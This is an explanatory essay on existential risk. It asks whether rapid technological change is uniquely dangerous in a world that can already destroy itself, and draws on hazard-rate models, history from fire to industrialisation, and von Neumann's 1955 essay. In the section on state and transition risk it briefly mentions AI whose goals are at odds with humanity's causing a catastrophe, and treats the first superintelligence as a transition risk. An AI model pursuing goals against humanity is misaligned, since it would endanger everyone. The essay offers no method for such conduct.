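# Whether a world able to destroy itself makes rapid technological change uniquely dangerous

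## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Existential risk research is the study of events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A recurring claim in the field is that fast, sweeping technological change is more dangerous now than the taming of fire, the invention of writing or the spread of steam power were. Humanity now holds nuclear weapons and other means of killing people in very large numbers, and it depends on food, energy and communication systems that can fail together. According to this argument, the mistakes, disputes and upheavals that come with any great change can therefore now end in catastrophe. Some critics accept the danger but conclude that a world already at risk should instead move faster, to reach safety sooner.

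The claim is older than modern AI, though most writers now have AI in mind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for instance, argues that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably drive very rapid technological development in general.

The word "uniquely" could refer to any of three comparisons, which can be illustrated with a cheap new method of engineering viruses. The unarmed-world comparison is between the method's arrival in today's world and its arrival in a world that had never built a nuclear weapon or any other means of mass destruction. The pace comparison is about whether, given today's weapons, the method does more harm if it spreads in five years than if it spreads in fifty. The historical comparison is between the method and the great changes of the past, such as fire or steam. History bears directly only on the historical comparison, and even there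 the evidence is hard to interpret, because population, wealth, medicine and government have changed along with the weapons. Nobody has watched one technology arrive in two otherwise identical worlds, so the unarmed-world comparison has to rest on mechanisms and models.

A person can accept one of these comparisons and reject another. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), told the interviewer Andy Fitch to picture humanity walking along a narrow ledge, on the most dangerous stretch it will ever have to cross. Someone can agree with that and still not know whether technological progress should speed up. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), which presents an economic model of the question, Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the present may well be a once-in-history period of danger, but that faster progress across the board would typically lower the chance that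 a catastrophe ever happens.

### What counts as destruction

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Ord gave Fitch two examples of the second: a collapse so deep that people live as foragers permanently, and an inescapable global totalitarian regime. Definitions differ on borderline cases. In conference slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner require that global welfare fall to about zero permanently. A lasting tyranny might or might not meet that test, depending on how bad life under it was.

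A catastrophe is existential only if humanity never recovers from it. A war that killed half the world's people would not qualify if the survivors' descendants rebuilt, even if rebuilding took five centuries.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) uses a lower threshold than extinction. Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless policing and global governance become much stronger. He defines civilizational devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people (about 1.2 billion today) or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He chose this threshold because he wanted to know when the stakes would justify drastic measures such as mass surveillance, and he thought that even people who distrust surveillance would accept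 much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

"Able to destroy itself" therefore describes two different abilities. The lower bar requires showing that existing weapons could kill more than a billion people or cripple the world economy for a decade, and a large nuclear war is the obvious candidate. The higher bar is much harder to meet, because it requires showing that those weapons could leave no survivors, or only survivors whose descendants never recover. Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He estimates that the world had 70,000 nuclear warheads at the Cold War peak, yet he counts the atomic bomb as a gray ball because making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive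 to produce.

Forecasts for pandemics give some idea of how much less likely extinction may be than catastrophe. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and practised forecasters estimated the chances of various disasters. The practised forecasters put the chance of a catastrophic pandemic by 2100 at about 1 per cent, and the chance of one causing extinction at 0.01 per cent or less. Such events have no precedent, so the exact figures deserve little trust, but a gap of a hundredfold or more is hard to ignore. Showing that a world can devastate itself is not enough to show that it can cause its own extinction.

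Devastation can still affect long-run survival indirectly. Ord treats war between great powers as a risk factor, something that may not end humanity by itself but makes other disasters more likely. He told Fitch that ruling out such a war for the coming century would remove perhaps a tenth of all existential risk.

### Hazard rates and the chance of survival

To compare a short, dangerous period with a long, mildly dangerous one, risk theorists use the hazard rate: the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Add the hazard rate up over a stretch of time and the result is the risk accumulated over that stretch. Add it up over all future time and the result is cumulative risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the hazard rate at time $t$ as $\delta_t$. At each moment the probability of having survived so far, $S$, shrinks in proportion to the hazard rate,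 and it follows that

$$S_t = \exp\left(-\int_0^t \delta_s \, ds\right)$$

or, over the whole future, $S = \exp(-\text{cumulative risk})$.

Suppose the hazard rate is a constant 0.1 per cent a year. Over 1,000 years, the cumulative risk is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, so humanity's chance of surviving the millennium is $\exp(-1)$, or about 37 per cent. Multiplying 0.999 by itself a thousand times gives nearly the same answer. Cumulative risk can exceed 1, so it is not a probability, and a value of 1 does not rule out survival.

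How the hazard rate changes over time matters more than its level today. The table compares a constant rate of 0.1 per cent with one that starts at 0.1 per cent but halves every century, and with a constant rate of 1 in 870,000 a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take the last figure from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who estimated that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is below it.

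| Hazard rate | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years | Survives indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year, constant | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% | 0 |
| 0.1% a year at first, halving every century | 93.0% | 86.6% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| 1 in 870,000 a year, constant | 99.99% | 99.9% | 98.9% | 0 |

Any constant hazard rate above zero, however small, reduces the chance of indefinite survival to zero. Indefinite survival is possible only if the rate falls towards zero fast enough for its total over all time to remain finite. People who think the present hazard is high but still hope for a long future must therefore hope that they live in a "time of perils", a limited period of high risk followed by a safe one.

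The formula does not specify what raises or lowers the hazard rate, and modellers make very different assumptions about this. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology and can rise or fall as technology advances. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of economic growth under transformative AI, includes a scenario in which nobody works to reduce the risk and the hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption. In that scenario, steady exponential growth raises the hazard rate by the same amount every year, indefinitely. Much of the disagreement over whether growth is dangerous comes from this choice of function, and there is very little data to settle it.

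Hazard rates also make the comparison with an unarmed world more exact. Suppose existing arsenals create a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, and a new technology would create a hazard of 0.05 per cent a year in a world without those arsenals. If the two together come to 0.15 per cent, the armed world is more dangerous, but the new technology adds no more danger there than it would in an unarmed world. The weapons make the change more dangerous only if the combined hazard exceeds 0.15 per cent, which could happen if the technology puts existing weapons into more hands or unsettles the balance between states that own them. Defenders of the claim therefore need to show that the weapons and the technology interact, not only that each is dangerous.

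### Risks of a state and risks of a transition

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risks, which last as long as the world stays in a certain condition, from step risks, which come from changing that condition. Step risks are also called transition risks. Ord took up the distinction in *The Precipice*.

Nuclear war is a state risk. A war could start in any year that countries keep their arsenals ready, so the danger builds up over time. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopedia-style entry, makes the same point about asteroids, since a large one is more likely to have struck by 2030 than by 2029 unless people learn to deflect them. The standard example of a transition risk is the creation of the first superintelligent AI, a system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The danger comes from introducing the system, and doing so over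 more years does not in general increase it. In the terms of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, state risk depends on how advanced technology is, while transition risk depends on how fast technology is advancing and drops to zero if development stops.

Confusing the two can distort the arithmetic. Ord puts the chance that AI with goals at odds with humanity's causes an existential catastrophe this century at about 10 per cent. Spread evenly over a hundred years, that is roughly 0.1 per cent a year, the same as in the worked case above. But an even spread treats AI like an arsenal, which poses a similar danger every year. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues instead that the risk spikes when the first superintelligent system arrives. Cumulative risk then stops rising, because either the catastrophe has happened or the system can prevent all others. McAleese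 derives this last assumption from the definition of superintelligence. If no system could remove every other danger, cumulative risk could keep rising.

A single technology can carry both transition risk and state risk. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was a pure transition risk, because one test would settle whether it could happen. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) recounts that physicists soon dismissed the worry. The nuclear arsenals that followed have posed a state risk ever since.

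The claim about rapid change depends largely on how total risk divides between state risk and transition risk. Existing destructive capacity is mostly a source of state risk, while a new technology brings transition risk and may leave a new state risk behind it. Delay can lower the transition risk by giving people time to prepare, as McAleese notes, but state risks accumulate in the meantime. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, reports that he judged the state risks of waiting to be low compared with the step risk from AI. The EA Forum entry similarly concludes that most of the danger lies in transitions, because man-made risks are much larger than natural ones and tend to be transition risks, while natural risks tend to be state risks. That inference seems too quick, since nuclear war is man-made and McAleese reasonably counts it as a state risk. Estimating how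 dangerous a heavily armed world is without further technological change requires evidence about the weapons themselves.

### Where the claim comes from

The worry developed among the scientists who made nuclear weapons possible. Bostrom relates that Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, tried to persuade fellow physicists not to publish on it. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. Two years later the magazine introduced its Doomsday Clock, set at seven minutes to midnight. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists warned that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". That same year, the mathematician John von Neumann published an essay about technology outgrowing the space available on Earth.

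Philosophers and popular writers later turned a warning about one weapon into a thesis about a period of history. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit discussed what such a period would mean for the long-term future. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote the best-known description of a time of perils in the 1990s. Bostrom distinguished existential risks from other catastrophes in 2002, and Beard and Torres date the emergence of a unified research field to that decade. Ord's version of the thesis, in *The Precipice*, is that humanity's power has grown exponentially over the past few centuries while its wisdom has not kept up.

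In January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set out the prominent form of the argument on a slide. It has three steps: technology has raised the risk of existential catastrophe; the present is therefore a once-in-history time of perils; and faster progress could raise the risk further, so concern for the long term should favour slowing down. They reject the third step. They accept the second, but remark that people have defended it "surprisingly little, for its importance".

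## What fire, writing and industrialisation put at risk

Calling the present a uniquely dangerous period in history implies that earlier upheavals put less at stake for humanity as a whole. The usual comparisons are with control of fire, which took hundreds of thousands of years to become common; writing, which took about five thousand years to reach most people; and industrialisation, which changed most of the world in about two hundred.

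### Fire

Early humans used fire long before they could light one. The best early evidence comes from Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa, where excavators found burnt bone, burnt stone and ash together in a layer about a million years old. *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave* (Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on 32 pale animal bones from an older layer. Infrared spectroscopy and a new method that makes burnt bone glow under blue light both showed that all 32 were burnt. The older layer's magnetic signature fits any date between 1.79 and 1.07 million years ago. Wildfires do not burn deep inside caves, so someone probably carried the fire in and kept it going. Gowlett's *The discovery of fire by humans* (2016) lists traces about 1.5 million years old at open-air sites in Kenya, but natural burning is hard to rule out there.

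Regular use of fire came much later. MacDonald, Scherjon and colleagues (2021), in *Middle Pleistocene fire use*, find that traces of fire become very visible from about 400,000 years ago, at a similar time across much of the Old World. They take this as a sign that groups were learning from one another. The timing is similar only on a geological scale, though, so the spread could have taken thousands of years.

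When people learned to make fire is even less certain. Nature Asia's *Early evidence for deliberate fire-making* (2025) describes a find at Barnham in eastern England, where heated sediment about 415,000 years old lay near cracked flint axes and two fragments of pyrite, a mineral that gives off sparks when struck. Pyrite is rare in the area, so the excavators think people brought it there to light fires. The previous earliest evidence of fire-making was 50,000 years old. Some researchers have argued that only modern humans could make fire, according to *Geochemical Evidence for the Control of Fire by Middle Palaeolithic Hominins*. If the excavators are right about the pyrite, that view is wrong, because the Barnham sediment is about 100,000 years older than the oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens*.

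Nobody knows how many people the use of fire reached within one lifetime. Researchers can only estimate the size of populations that old. *Sustainable human population density in Western Europe* (Rodríguez, Willmes and colleagues, 2022), for example, uses climate maps to model how many people the region could support between 560,000 and 360,000 years ago. If the skill passed between small, scattered bands, it might have reached a few neighbouring groups in one lifetime.

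Fire has hurt people for as long as they have used it. Cuddihy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Burn Selection*, cite nearly 11 million burns serious enough to need medical attention in 2004. More than 180,000 of them were fatal, or about one death for every 36,000 people then alive. They also propose that burns killed people often enough during human evolution to affect human genes. Evidence of large-scale damage in prehistory is harder to find. Daniau, d'Errico and Sánchez Goñi (2010), in *Testing the Hypothesis of Fire Use for Ecosystem Management*, measured microscopic charcoal in two seabed cores from off Iberia and France, covering the period from 70,000 to 10,000 years ago. Burning rose and fell with the climate, and they found no major disturbance of the kind they would expect if modern humans had set fire to whole landscapes when they arrived. The worst accidental fires could happen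 only once there were cities, such as the 1657 fire in Edo, now Tokyo, which may have killed 100,000 people.

This counts only direct harm. Anyone who also counts indirect harm can attribute most of the weapons ever built to fire, because it made metalworking, gunpowder and the steam engine possible.

Some human populations never had fire. *Homo floresiensis*, a small-brained human species, lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago. *Taphonomic analysis at Liang Bua reveals the behavioral and technological capabilities* (Veatch, Alamsyah and colleagues, 2026) reports no burning on any of 4,240 rodent bones and teeth from layers associated with the species. In a later layer associated with *Homo sapiens*, about a fifth showed burning. In recent times, some peoples used fire but could not make it. *Use it or lose it* (Arinyo i Prats, Sandgathe and colleagues, 2025)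 describes a survey of 93 hunter-gatherer groups that found several such cases, including the Sirionó of Bolivia, who raided nearby settlements for fire if all their own went out.

### Writing

Writing probably began independently in four places. The earliest scripts appeared in Mesopotamia and Egypt late in the fourth millennium BC, although scholars disagree about whether the Egyptians borrowed the idea from Mesopotamia. The oldest surviving Chinese writing dates from about 1250 BC and is developed enough to suggest that earlier stages were written on materials that have since rotted. In Mesoamerica, the region covering much of Mexico and northern Central America, writing dates from the first millennium BC or somewhat earlier. Archaeologists cannot date the oldest inscriptions there precisely enough to say which script came first.

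Only a small minority of people could read and write for most of writing's history. In ancient Egypt, by a common estimate, about one person in a hundred could read. Around 1820 about one in eight of the world's adults could, and most adults could not read until the second half of the twentieth century. Within a lifetime of writing's invention, probably a few thousand scribes at most had learned it. It affected more people than that, since the early texts from Uruk, a Mesopotamian city of some tens of thousands, are largely records of goods and labour.

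Those records suggest that writing did harm mainly by helping officials tax and conscript more people, more reliably, because they could write down who owed grain or work. Writing seems to have made large states more effective without being necessary to them, since the Inca governed millions of people and exacted labour from them using knotted cords instead of a script. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss therefore went too far when he argued that the chief function of early writing was to make enslavement easier. It is impossible to separate writing's share of the harm these states did, and written records also let people prove they had paid their debts and hold officials to written law.

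Writing could also disappear in one place without endangering anyone far away. Greek palace scribes wrote in Linear B until the palaces fell around 1200 BC, during the wider Late Bronze Age collapse, and Greece then had no writing for several centuries. Egypt kept its scribes throughout. Most people in Australia, the Americas, the Pacific and much of Africa lived without writing for thousands of years after its invention.

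### Industrialisation

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water from a coal mine by 1712, and James Watt patented a much more efficient design in 1769. Historians usually date Britain's industrial revolution from about 1760 to 1840, though these dates are partly conventional. Belgium, France, Germany and the United States followed during the nineteenth century, Japan after 1868, and much of the rest of Asia only after 1950.

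At first the growth was slow by modern standards. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimated that British output grew by a little under 2 per cent a year between 1801 and 1831, but output per person grew by only about half a per cent because the population was also rising quickly. By Angus Maddison's estimates, world income per person grew by 0.05 per cent a year from 1500 to 1820, about 0.5 per cent from 1820 to 1870, and 1.3 per cent from 1870 to 1913. Income takes about 1,400 years to double at the first rate and 54 at the last. For the first time, an ordinary person could expect to see the economy transformed within a lifetime. By 1830, when someone born in 1760 would have been 70, the change affected about 16 million people in Britain.

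Most of those people waited a long time for the benefits. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12 per cent. He called this gap "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the Manchester slums in the 1840s. Other historians estimate that wages grew faster, so the size of the gap is disputed. There is less dispute about conditions in the cities. In the 1840s life expectancy at birth was below 30 in Manchester and Liverpool, compared with about 40 in England and Wales as a whole. Demand from the cotton mills also helped to expand slavery in the United States, where the enslaved population grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860.

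Industry did its worst direct harm through war. Railways could carry and supply armies of millions, and factories could keep them armed for years. British guns fired about 1.5 million shells in the week before the Battle of the Somme in 1916. During the Second World War, American factories built about 300,000 military aircraft. The First World War killed 9 to 10 million soldiers and millions of civilians. Most estimates of deaths in the Second, including those from famine and disease, are between 60 and 85 million, or around 3 per cent of the world's people.

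Not all of that is due to industry. The Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in China from 1850 to 1864, killed at least 20 million people by most estimates, close to 2 per cent of the world's population. Most of the armies involved had little industrial equipment, and much of the death toll came from hunger and disease, as in older wars. But the Second World War killed several times as many people in less than half the time, and did so on several continents rather than almost entirely within one country. That war also ended with the use of nuclear weapons, which no pre-industrial economy could have built.

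Few people remained outside industry's reach by then. Perhaps a million people in the highlands of New Guinea had no direct contact with the industrial world until the 1930s, and a few small groups, such as the people of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean, still avoid contact.

| | Fire | Writing | Industrialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Use by about 1 million years ago, perhaps 1.5 million or more; making it by 415,000 or only 50,000 years ago | Late fourth millennium BC in Mesopotamia and Egypt; later in China and Mesoamerica | Britain, about 1760 to 1840 |
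| Time to spread | Hundreds of thousands of years | About 5,000 years to reach most adults | About 200 years, still incomplete |
| Reached within one lifetime | Unknown; perhaps a few neighbouring bands | A few thousand scribes and the tens of thousands they kept records on | About 16 million people in Britain, and many more through trade |
| Worst harm | Burns and local fires; in cities, up to about 100,000 deaths at once | Stronger taxation, forced labour and conquest; no separable death toll | Its part in wars that killed up to about 3 per cent of humanity |
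| Outside its reach | Whole populations, including *Homo floresiensis* | Most of humanity for thousands of years | By the mid-twentieth century, a few small groups |

The share of humanity exposed within one lifetime rises steeply from fire to writing to industrialisation. Three cases are too few to establish that the danger to the species rose with it. Industrialisation also made people much richer and, eventually, much healthier. Growth on that scale could still expand into new farmland, colonies and coalfields.

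### Why isolation limited the damage

*Extinction of the human species* (2025) points out that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, across all the environments people live in. For most of history, the people in these environments had little or no contact with one another. Suppose ten separate populations each have a 20 per cent chance of dying out in a given century. The chance that all ten die out is 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million, if their fates are independent, but 20 per cent if a single cause decides the fate of all ten. Real populations were never fully independent, since an ice age or a huge volcanic eruption affects many at once. But the damage from a failed harvest policy, a lost war or an uncontrolled fire usually stayed local.

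Neighbours could then replace the people who were lost. The Norse settlements in Greenland died out in the fifteenth century, but the Norse in Iceland and the Inuit in Greenland survived. Neighbours could also restore lost skills. According to Arinyo i Prats and colleagues, an epidemic in the 1820s killed the elders of the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows. They relearned these skills in the 1860s from Inuit who had migrated from Baffin Island.

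The same story shows that isolation could also do harm. The Polar Inuit went without kayaks for decades because there was nobody nearby to teach them, and a completely isolated group might never have recovered. Humanity was safest when its populations were far enough apart not to share every disaster but close enough to recolonise or teach one another afterwards.

Steamships weakened the protection that distance gave, and by 1918 isolation depended on someone deciding to enforce it. In November of that year the *Talune* brought pandemic influenza from Auckland to Western Samoa, where it killed about a fifth of the population. American Samoa, a short voyage away, turned ships back and recorded no deaths from the disease.

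### The Americas after 1492 and the Black Death

Two pre-industrial disasters might seem to undermine the whole argument, because each killed a far larger share of humanity than either world war did.

The first followed the arrival of Europeans in the Americas. In a 2019 synthesis of regional estimates, Alexander Koch and colleagues put the population of the Americas in 1492 at about 60 million. They estimate that by 1600 it had fallen by about 55 million, or roughly 90%, a loss equal to about a tenth of humanity. Nobody took a census in 1492, and other estimates of the starting population range from under 10 million to more than 100 million, so the toll could be much lower or higher. Smallpox, measles and influenza spread among people with no previous exposure. Conquest, forced labour and hunger made the epidemics deadlier.

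Genetic evidence supports the idea of a severe collapse but cannot settle its size. *The Legacy of Infectious Disease Exposure on the Genomic Diversity* used the genomes of 33 people from Mesoamerica to estimate the region's past effective population size. This is roughly the number of breeding adults that would produce the genetic variety seen today, and it is usually far smaller than the actual population. The estimate falls by 95 per cent, from about 94,000 some 1,050 years ago to about 4,800 around 200 years ago. Because the peak comes well before Columbus, either some of the decline preceded his arrival or the small sample makes a sudden crash look like a gradual decline over many generations. Specialists in such data consider the second explanation more likely.

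The population of the Americas probably took about three and a half centuries to return to 60 million, around 1850. By then, most people there were European settlers, enslaved Africans, or their descendants. Many Indigenous peoples never regained their former numbers, and some societies disappeared. The population total therefore doesn't reflect most of what the survivors had lost.

The Black Death, an epidemic of plague, reached Europe in 1347 along trade routes from Asia and had spread across most of the continent by 1353. Most estimates are that it killed between a third and 60 per cent of Europe's people, or about 25 to 50 million. It also killed a large part of the population of the Middle East and North Africa. Estimates of up to 200 million deaths across Eurasia rest on very thin records. The toll was uneven even within Europe. Adam Izdebski and colleagues used ancient pollen to track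 how much land people were farming, and found in 2022 that some regions collapsed while others, including much of Poland and Ireland, showed no sign of collapse.

Europe as a whole took roughly 150 to 200 years to regain its earlier population, partly because the plague kept coming back. England took longer. Its population fell from nearly 5 million before the epidemic to about half that a few years later, and did not return to its old level until the seventeenth century.

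Sudden contact between populations that had long been apart was enough to cause both disasters, without modern weapons. The Spanish had steel, horses and a few guns, but smallpox probably reached the Inca empire before Francisco Pizarro's army did. By some reconstructions, the world's population fell by about 15 per cent between 1340 and 1400. That would put the fourteenth century close to Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation, although wars and famines in China account for part of the fall.

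Humanity as a whole survived because neither disaster reached everyone. In 1350 no ship or caravan could carry plague to the Americas or Australia. After 1492, the population collapse in the Americas did not threaten Europe, Asia and Africa, which gained maize and potatoes. The isolation that protected the Americas from the Black Death had also left their people without immunity to the diseases that arrived later. Separation therefore protected the species better than it protected any particular people.

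Most past societies probably faced a higher chance of ruin than a rich country does today. Both cases are still consistent with the narrower claim that a disaster in one place could rarely kill everyone.

### How low was the natural risk of extinction?

Written records cover only about five thousand years, too short a time to reveal anything about very rare events. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, looked instead at how long humans have existed. This method covers all natural causes at once, including unknown ones that a list of hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes might leave out.

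It assumes a constant hazard rate. The higher that rate, the more surprising a long record of survival becomes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. With a hazard of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. With a hazard of 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, which makes higher rates unlikely but far from impossible. A longer record gives a tighter bound:

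| Record of survival | Rate that would make it a 1-in-10 event | Rate that would make it a 1-in-a-million event |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, fossils from Ethiopia) | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
| 315,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, fossil from Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 a year | 1 in 23,000 a year |
| 2 million years (genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 a year | 1 in 140,000 a year |

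The well-known figure of 1 in 870,000 is the most optimistic bound. It depends on the lower standard of confidence and on treating the survival of the whole genus as humanity's own record. The second choice is debatable, because every species in the genus except *Homo sapiens* has died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared their bounds with extinction rates for mammals and found them consistent. That holds for the looser bounds, but the highest mammal estimate, 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, is about 1 in 560,000 a year, which is above the tightest bound. Humans may well be safer than a typical mammal, since they eat almost anything and live almost everywhere, but that argument is separate from the comparison of rates.

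A more basic worry is that a long record of survival might reflect luck, because only a species that has survived can look back at its past. To test this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed that after humans first appear, some further step, such as language or science, must happen before anyone can study the record. They then asked how much this would distort the estimate under four assumptions about when that step happens.

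If science develops by chance at a constant rate, the distortion is small. The bounds loosen by less than a factor of two, however long science takes to develop on average. This is because in a very dangerous world, only species that developed science unusually fast would survive to study their past, and they would find a short record, whereas humans find a long one. The argument fails only if early science was practically impossible, for instance if science always took almost exactly 200,000 years to develop. Every species able to study its past would then find a 200,000-year record, whether its world was dangerous or safe.

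The team find that assumption implausible. With an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be one in hundreds of millions. Anyone who accepts that much luck needs a reason to think that a much faster route to science was even less likely. The team also note that some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. If timing varied that much within one species, a rigid timetable looks doubtful. This evidence is suggestive at best, since art is not science, but the burden of proof seems to fall on those who defend the timetable.

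Geology gives the same general picture. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit the Earth about once in 6 million years, and mass extinctions have occurred about once in 30 million. Very large volcanic eruptions are the exception. By one estimate, they happen as often as every 17,000 years. The largest of the past 2 million years happened about 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

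None of this bounds the risk from technology, because the method assumes that today's hazard is no higher than the average over the whole record, and for nearly all of that record nobody had nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. Modern conditions can also amplify natural dangers. Air travel can spread a new disease, and a state might mistake an asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The bound still helps a little in such cases. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that for natural diseases to now carry a yearly extinction risk above 1 in 1,000, modern conditions must have multiplied the risk by at least 14 on their most cautious bound and 870 on their most optimistic.

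The paper illustrates how much larger man-made risks might be with President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 was between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the paper's most cautious bound on natural risk. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an illustrative assumption, so the comparison shows only that a small probability of extinction from war is enough to outweigh natural risk.

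The same survival method gives almost no reassurance about nuclear weapons. They have existed for 81 years, and at the one-in-ten standard, surviving that long rules out only extinction risks above about 1 in 35 a year.

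## Von Neumann's argument that the planet has run out of room

Distance and spare land limited the damage from earlier upheavals, and even the first industrial economies could expand into new farmland and colonies. In June 1955 John von Neumann argued in *Can We Survive Technology?* that this protection was running out. Von Neumann, a mathematician, had worked on the first atomic bombs and then joined the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme. His essay appeared in the *Fortune* magazine series "The Fabulous Future: America in 1980". Ellenberg (2025), in *The Prophet of the Atomic Age*, describes it as the exception to the series' cheerful tone.

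The idea of a closed world was already half a century old when von Neumann wrote. In *The Geographical Pivot of History*, the geographer Halford Mackinder (1904) observed that states had claimed almost all the land on Earth. Until then, he thought, much of the force of social upheavals had dissipated in unknown territory. From now on, their effects would return from the far side of the globe and break weak states and economies. He compared the difference to that between a shell landing in an earthwork and one bursting inside a ship. Von Neumann added an explanation of why technology had needed more and more space.

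### Why faster technology needed more space

Von Neumann argued that industrial technology made energy cheaper, control easier and communication faster, and that each of these made the other two more effective. Together they sped up trade, manufacturing, migration and government. He thought people mostly used this speed to do larger things in the same time instead of finishing sooner, because human reaction times and habits still limited how fast they could act. For example, a trading company might still need a month to settle on a plan, but with railways and the telegraph the plan could cover a continent.

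From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, this growth relieved the tensions that technology created, through new territory and closer political integration. The Earth's finite size puts an end to the territorial expansion. Von Neumann traced some signs of the crisis back to 1914 and thought it was plainly visible by the 1940s.

The essay contains no equations, but a simple one captures the reasoning. If an operation moves at speed $v$ for a time $T$, it covers a distance

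$$d = vT$$

While human habits hold $T$ constant, doubling the speed doubles the distance. But no two points on the Earth's surface are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so once $d$ reaches that limit, any further increase in speed shortens $T$. An army marching 30 kilometres a day covers 900 kilometres in a month. A steamship travelling at 28 kilometres an hour covers 20,000 kilometres in the same time. A jet flying at 800 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 25 hours, and a long-range missile covers 10,000 kilometres in about half an hour.

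Von Neumann offers no measurements to support the first step of his argument, which is a generalisation. Greater speed also shortened the time operations took, long before they had run out of room to expand. By the 1870s, a telegram from London could reach India in hours, while a letter took weeks. He allowed for this by claiming only that speed had extended the reach of operations more than it had shortened their duration. That seems plausible for trade and empire, but it is hard to check.

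### States too small to survive a defeat

His main example was war. He argued that by 1940 even the larger countries of western Europe were too small to survive a serious military defeat, and only Russia was large enough. France had fallen in six weeks that summer, while the Soviet Union lost huge areas in 1941 and fought on. Since then, better aircraft and communications alone might have made even Russia too small. Nuclear weapons took the same trend to its extreme. He predicted that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

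Weapons were also developing faster than defences. During the First World War, people said that the admiral commanding the British battle fleet could lose the empire in an afternoon, but navies then were fairly safe from technological surprise. Von Neumann feared that with nuclear weapons, even a minor invention could decide a war before the other side had time to devise a countermeasure. He made the same point in another article, *Defense in Atomic War*, where he argued that knowing how to counter all fifty of an enemy's possible tricks would not be enough, because the defender would have to counter them "almost at the very instant they occur".

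Von Neumann saw little chance of a stable, passive balance between the United States and the Soviet Union, because they could do so much damage. Other countries were practically defenceless. He thought such conditions would have led to war in any recent century, but he considered it presumptuous to say firmly whether they would do so again by 1980.

### Energy, automation and climate control

To show that the problem extended beyond the bomb, von Neumann described three civilian technologies that he expected to develop quickly. The first was nuclear power, which he thought might make energy as free as "the unmetered air" within a few decades. The second was the large-scale conversion of one element into another. The third was automation. Some machines of the time already contained 10,000 vacuum tubes and performed millions of operations a second with only a few errors a day or week. He expected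 their successors to run factories and help plan economies.

Climate control interested him most. He suggested that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. Dust from the 1883 Krakatoa eruption stayed in the stratosphere for about three years. If it had stayed for fifteen, it might have cooled the world by six degrees, and the last ice age was only fifteen degrees colder than the present. People could therefore change the climate deliberately, for instance by spreading a thin layer of coloured matter over ice to make it absorb more sunlight and melt. He thought this would cost about as much as building a railway system. Action in the Arctic could alter the weather in temperate countries, so climate control would tie nations' affairs together more thoroughly than the threat of nuclear war had.

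Von Neumann saw the same two features in all these technologies. The knowledge that made them useful also made them dangerous, so people who learned to improve the climate would also learn how to wage climatic war. The technologies' effects could reach from any point on Earth to any other, while governments still controlled only their own territory.

### Why he rejected bans, and what he proposed instead

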